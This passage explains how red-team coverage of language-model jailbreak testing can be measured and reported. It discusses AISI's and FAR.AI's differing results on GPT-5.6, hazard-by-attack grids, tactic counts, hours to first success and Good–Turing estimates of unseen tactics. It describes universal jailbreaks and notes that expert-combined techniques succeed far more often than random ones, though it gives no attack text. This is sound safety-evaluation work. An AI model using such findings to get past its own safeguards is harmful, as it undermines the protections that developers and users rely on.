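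Two testers got different results for GPT-5.6. FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol. But Penligent, a security company summarising OpenAI's system card, says that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to launch. Some took only hours, with extensive access to information about the system that an ordinary user wouldn't have. Both results can be true, because OpenAI may have fixed what AISI found before FAR.AI ran its attacks, and FAR.AI used only publicly documented techniques. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum.

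OpenAI also reports using more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Some of that search may have come after AISI's tests, so the two efforts can't be compared directly. But expert testers were still finding universal jailbreaks up to launch, so it would be hard to argue that automation on this scale had made them unnecessary.

### Ways to report coverage

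A grid of hazards against attack types is the easiest coverage measure to read, because an empty cell shows that nobody tried that combination. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* applies every attack to every hazard, so its eleven hazards and eleven scored attacks make 121 cells.

A filled cell in the MLCommons grid can still represent very little testing. Each cell has 24 prompts per model, so if none succeed, the upper bound on the success rate is about 12%, even if we treat the prompts as independent, which they aren't because they all use the same attack. MLCommons claims to cover its attack categories, not every variant within them. The grid also excludes conversations, images, agents with tools, and unpublished techniques.

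The number of distinct tactics gives a better idea of variety, but FAR.AI's list of more than 60 techniques isn't comparable to WildTeaming's 5,688 tactics, which are much more narrowly defined. Counting tactics also doesn't show how people combined them or how well they used them.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* reports that FAR.AI's software assembled 1,000 attacks at random from a list of techniques, and that experts guided the assembly of another 500 from the same list. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the random attacks yielded 18 universal jailbreaks, while the expert-guided ones yielded 231 from half as many attempts. Most of the difference must have come from how the experts chose and combined the techniques.

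The random attacks do nearly meet the conditions for the zero-success bound, because they are random draws from a defined set. With no successes in 1,000, at most about 0.3% of the attacks that the software could assemble are likely to be universal jailbreaks. If the software combined 60 techniques three at a time, for example, 0.3% of the 34,220 possible combinations would still be about 100 attacks.

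Hours to first success are closer to what an attacker would care about. They can be used to compare systems that all break eventually, and testers who never succeed can report the hours they spent as a minimum. But the first success depends on the luckiest or most skilled person in the group, so it tends to come sooner when more people take part. This measure also doesn't show whether a second attack would be harder to find.

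Published times can also leave out the hours spent by people who failed. One attacker took 30 hours to find the only high-risk weakness reported in Anthropic's production system, but participants spent 1,736 hours on the system in total. The total is closer to the hours of work a company would need to find the weakness by running another bounty.

If each further 100 hours of testing produces as many new jailbreaks as the last, the testers probably have many left to find. A falling rate suggests that this group is running out of jailbreaks it knows how to find. To calculate the rate, researchers have to record when testers found each jailbreak and decide when two are different enough to count separately. The rates that Cunningham and colleagues report are averages over a whole campaign, so they don't show whether new jailbreaks were becoming rarer.

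According to the Good–Turing estimate from statistics, the chance that the next success will use a new tactic is about equal to the share of successes so far whose tactic has appeared only once. If testers have 100 successful attacks and 30 of them use a tactic that no other success shares, about 30% of further successes should use a tactic they haven't seen. The estimate assumes that the same kind of attackers continue in the same way, so it doesn't account for a newly invented technique or a more skilled team. It also can't be used when there are no successes to classify.

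Partial successes can fill some of that gap. On the fifth day of Anthropic's public demonstration, nobody had yet passed every level, so a curve of complete jailbreaks per hour would have been flat. A daily count of the people who had reached each level might have shown how close some of them were.
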